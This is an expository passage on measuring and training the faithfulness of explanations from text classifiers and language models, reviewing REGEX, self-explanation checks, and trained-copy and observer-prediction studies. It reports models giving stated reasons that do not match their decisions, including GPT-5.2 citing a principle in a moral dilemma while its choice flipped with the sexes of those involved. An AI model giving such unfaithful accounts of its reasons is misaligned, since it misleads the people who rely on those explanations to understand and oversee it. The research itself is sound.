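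## Training explanations to match the model's own behaviour

A planted word such as "vok" can expose a classifier that shows "idiot" as the explanation for a decision it made for another reason, but the test doesn't correct the explanation. To correct it, a developer needs a training target other than a lexicon, which records the words people regard as good reasons. The developer can instead measure which words affect the model's decisions and train its explanations to match.

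SelfExplain could use such a target with little change. Suppose the full "biggest idiot" sentence has a 0.95 probability of being toxic. Deleting "the biggest idiot" lowers this to 0.90, and deleting "on the planet" lowers it to 0.60, so the measured effects d_j are 0.05 and 0.35. If the local layer gives the two phrases relevance scores r_j of 0.45 and 0.05, a simple loss would be

L_match = Σ_j (r_j − d_j)² = 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.25

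Training would raise the score of the planet fragment and lower the score of the insult, which is the reverse of what LEXplain's word list does. The developer could freeze the encoder and the main classifier and adjust only the local layer. This would change only the displayed explanation, which is a fault in lexicon supervision but the purpose here, because the explanation is meant to match the classifier's behaviour.

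This approach aims directly at faithfulness but gives no control over what the reasons look like. A classifier that flags a friendly post because of "finna" would learn to show "finna", and the person who wrote the post would see a word from their dialect given as the reason for a toxicity label, which most people would find objectionable. Matching doesn't fix the classifier, but a developer who saw the explanation could then suppress the word, as Liu and Avci did with identity terms.

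### Attention that follows measured importance

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tried a version of this idea on BERT. Their method, REGEX, scores each word with integrated gradients and trains the attention weights towards those scores. It also masks the lowest-scoring words (15 to 20 per cent of the text worked best) and trains the attention on the masked text towards the same scores:

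L_match = KL(attention on full text, scores) + KL(attention on masked text, scores)

The scores come from the classifier itself, so nobody has to write a list or mark any texts. But REGEX calculates them for the correct label. When there are more than two labels, the evidence for the correct label can differ from the evidence for the label the classifier chose.

REGEX also trains the classifier for robustness. One extra loss penalises the classifier if a tiny adversarial change to the word vectors alters its output, and another penalises steep gradients. Altogether, training takes 2.1 times as long.

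The table shows what each part contributed on SST. Li, He and colleagues rescale both deletion measures to run from 0 to 1, so that higher values are better for both, including sufficiency. They rank the words by attention multiplied by its gradient ("scaled attention") and by DeepLift, a method related to integrated gradients.

| Training | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift |
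|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Attention matching only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robustness only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Robustness training produced most of the improvement. Attention matching by itself lowered comprehensiveness, and it helped only in combination with the other losses. The matching loss trains the attention weights directly, yet on three sets of Amazon reviews their comprehensiveness fell even when attention matching was combined with robustness training, in one case from 0.31 to 0.14.

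A robust classifier probably reacts less erratically to the fragments that deletion tests produce. If so, REGEX improved the scores mainly by changing the classifier, and only slightly by fitting the explanation to it. With REGEX, classifiers trained from different random starts also agreed more often on the most important quarter of the words, with overlaps of 0.41 to 0.56, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for ordinary training. F1 on SST fell only slightly, from 90.1 to 89.7.

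### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can label a text and then answer a question about which words mattered. Researchers call this answer a *self-explanation*. The same network produces the label and the explanation, but ordinary training doesn't require the explanation to describe how the model produced the label. The training data also includes many explanations written by people, so the model can give a plausible reason for almost any label.

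*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), from the group that developed masked fine-tuning, introduces a check that needs no access to the model's probabilities. The researchers ask the model for one of three things: a list of the words it needs to judge the text, a copy of the text with those words blacked out, or a *counterfactual*, which is a small edit that would reverse the label. They then give the edited text to the same model in a new conversation, because the earlier request could otherwise influence its answer. If the explanation is faithful, the model should answer "unknown" when the words are blacked out and change its label after a counterfactual edit.

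The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model wrote good counterfactuals for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

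Other researchers disagree about how bad the untrained explanations are. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that they can correlate with human judgement without fully following the model's decision process, although asking for counterfactuals helped. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found them less faithful than post-hoc scores. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found nearly the opposite with four open models, tested on film-review sentences and news articles about forced labour. Masking the words a model named weakened its answer at least as much as masking the words people marked, and masking the first few words it named weakened the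 answer more than masking the top words from post-hoc methods.

Two differences in method probably explain some of this. Brandl and Eberle asked for reasons only when the model had answered correctly, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included the mistakes. Brandl and Eberle also masked the words in each self-explanation starting with those whose removal had the largest effect, but masked the post-hoc methods' words in the order each method ranked them. When they masked the self-explanation words in random order, the effect was weaker. So the models named influential words, but the experiment doesn't show that they could identify which ones mattered most.

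A model's reasons can also be compared with words known to be good evidence for the task. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, did this for DeepSeek-R1, taking the evidence from simple linear classifiers. On news topics, the model's explanations mentioned 53 per cent of the strongest supporting words when its label was correct and 47 per cent when it was wrong. But removing supporting words from the articles left the model's accuracy at 84.75 per cent, only slightly lower than the 85.37 per cent after random words were removed, which suggests that words important to one classifier can matter little to another. As Patil acknowledges, the comparison measures agreement with an outside baseline, not faithfulness. The same is true of a comparison with a lexicon.

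### Training on the word that matters most

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) derive training explanations from the model's own predictions. They use Tulu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2. For each text, they black out one word at a time and calculate how much the probability of the predicted label falls. The word that causes the largest fall when blacked out becomes the reason the model is trained to give. In "I hate waking up early", labelled negative, that word might be "hate". They build three training explanations from it: the word itself, the sentence with "hate" blacked out, and the counterfactual "I love waking up early". For the counterfactual, the model replaces "hate" with a word that favours its second most probable label.

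Doi and colleagues trained separate models on each form, using 50,000 explanations and 10,000 examples from Tulu 2's original training to preserve its other skills. They then tested whether the label changed when the model read the edited text in a new session. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed, for the larger model:

| Form of explanation | Tweets: before | Tweets: after | Sentence pairs: before | Sentence pairs: after | News: before | News: after |
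|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 14.0 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |
| One word blacked out | 11.0 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 14.9 | 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 | 59.5 | 24.3 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 41.7 |

Across both model sizes, the percentage rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on the correct labels of the same tasks brought little improvement and often made the explanations worse, so practice on the tasks doesn't explain the gain.

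The percentages are still low, partly because blacking out one word often doesn't change the label. On tweets, the constructed one-word targets passed only 34.2 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30.4 per cent for the larger. With two labels, if blacking out any single word can reverse the prediction, blacking out the most influential one should. So for about two thirds of the tweets, no one-word answer could have passed, and a failed check doesn't mean that the model named the wrong word. The trained models reached 30.0 and 25.5 per cent, fairly close to the limit set by the targets.

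Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. When the larger model could list any number of words for a tweet, training raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent. Learning to name words in tweets also raised the score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. The other two forms of explanation transferred poorly to new tasks. Perhaps most interestingly, a model that had learned only to name the decisive word in a tweet also became better at writing counterfactual tweets, which requires producing a whole sentence with the opposite label.

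Doi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have gained a general ability to explain themselves faithfully. They point out that a model trained on tweets picks words like "hate" and "not" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This rules out a fixed list of words, but the model could still be picking whichever word is most typical of the label, a simpler strategy that was enough for Hsia and colleagues' program to pass a different test.

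Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but in one setting the larger model's accuracy on news fell from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent after training. The training targets were measured on the model before training, although users would receive explanations from the trained model. If its labels have changed that much, some of those measurements are out of date.

### Training a copy to explain the original

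In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by freezing the model they want to explain and training a copy of it to produce the explanations. In the experiment closest to text classification, the original model answers a multiple-choice exam question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The researchers remove the hint, record whether the answer changes and what it changes to, and train the copy to predict both. They choose the hints so that the answer changes in roughly half the cases, since otherwise the copy could do well by always predicting no change.

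They also trained a different model on the same reports, to find out whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. The figures are the percentage of reports that were right in every respect:

| Model explained | Trained copy of itself | Trained other model | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Each model served as the "other model" for its counterpart, and the copy did better in both cases, so its advantage can't come simply from one model being better at explaining. Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, so its usual output would have been that a hint had no effect.

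Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can draw on its own internal workings in a way that other models can't. Shared knowledge could also explain the advantage. The copy still has the knowledge that the original uses to answer exam questions, so it could work out what it would say without the hint and compare this with the answer it can see. Another model would often arrive at a different unaided answer. The copy's report would then be accurate even if it had no access to how the original used the hint. In a further experiment, the copy correctly predicted the effect of altering the original's internal values in 64.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.1 per cent for the other model. This result is somewhat harder to explain by shared knowledge alone.

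The difference has no practical importance for someone who only wants to know whether the hint had an effect. A bigger limitation is that the user has to name the possible cause in the question. To ask whether a post would still be classified as toxic without "finna", a moderator must already suspect that word or ask about every word in turn.

### Can an observer predict what the model will do?

An explanation that gives a model's real reasons should help people predict the model's decisions in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test untrained self-explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The inputs are short descriptions built from seven existing datasets. One, for example, describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The researchers paired each of 7,000 inputs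 with another real case that differed in at most two features, such as age or blood pressure.

The observers were five other language models. Each saw the first case and the answer, and predicted the model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

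If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The gain is negative if explanations make observers less accurate.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the shortfall from 100 per cent was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a perfect observer of Qwen3-32B could still have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent using its explanations.

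Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gains below are averages for the three best models in each family:

| Family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

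In every family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues emphasise this advantage, which supports the finding about trained copies. But in the table, another model's explanation still provides about nine tenths of the benefit. Observers seem to benefit mostly from a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer. Such an account is useful, and one would expect a merely plausible explanation to provide it too.

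For the models listed, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, and highest on diabetes cases, at 42.8 per cent.

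The same test could be applied to phrase explanations. Suppose an observer is told that a classifier labelled "she is the biggest idiot on the planet" toxic because of "the biggest idiot", and must predict its label for "she is the biggest talent on the planet". The observer will expect "not toxic". If the classifier had actually reacted to the fragment containing "planet", LEXplain's convincing phrase would have misled the observer. This test uses only complete sentences, unlike a deletion test.

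### When the measurement is wrong

An explanation trained to match measurements also reproduces their errors. Doi and colleagues find their target by removing one word at a time, and their test of word lists also removes words, so a weakness in that procedure could affect both without showing up in the results. In "you total idiot, you utter moron", for example, removing either insult may barely change the model's output because the other remains. The procedure could then pick "total" and train the model to give that as the reason. Removing words in pairs would catch this case but requires many more runs, since a 20-word post has 190 pairs of words.

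Accurate measurements can also make poor training targets. Brandl and Eberle found that post-hoc methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens every input, and to details such as the name of a news agency. The model may well need the opening marker to process any input, but a model trained on those scores would learn to cite the marker as a reason for every label, which would not explain why two texts got different labels.

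Random errors in the targets are less of a worry, because with enough examples a model can learn the general pattern and ignore scattered mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to describe in words what their internal features respond to, and examined 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero. They found the trained model clearly at fault in only about 27 per cent of these, and blamed a poor reference label for 43.5 per cent. In one case, the reference label mentioned technical terms, while the trained model correctly described phrases of contrast such as "rather than". A model can't learn to ignore errors that always go in the same direction, as those from single-word deletion do when evidence is repeated.

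One way to reduce the problem is to limit explanations to what someone has measured. Anyone with access to the model can check whether "the label would change without this word" is true, but deleting the word can't establish that it is the reason for the label. The reports about hints are limited in this way. They also largely avoid the problem of strange fragments, because removing a hint leaves an ordinary exam question.

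The observer test could provide a check that doesn't share the target's faults, but Doi and colleagues left it for later work. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training incentive, but then it would no longer be an independent check. A model might also learn wording that helps the five observer models but means little to people.

Li, Guo and colleagues say that users must validate a model's reports with direct experiments when the stakes are high. For a classifier the size of BERT, those experiments are quick enough to replace the trained explanation altogether. Wang and colleagues needed only seconds to run LIME on 100 film reviews. Training a model to predict the results of such experiments makes more sense for large language models, where each run takes far more computation.
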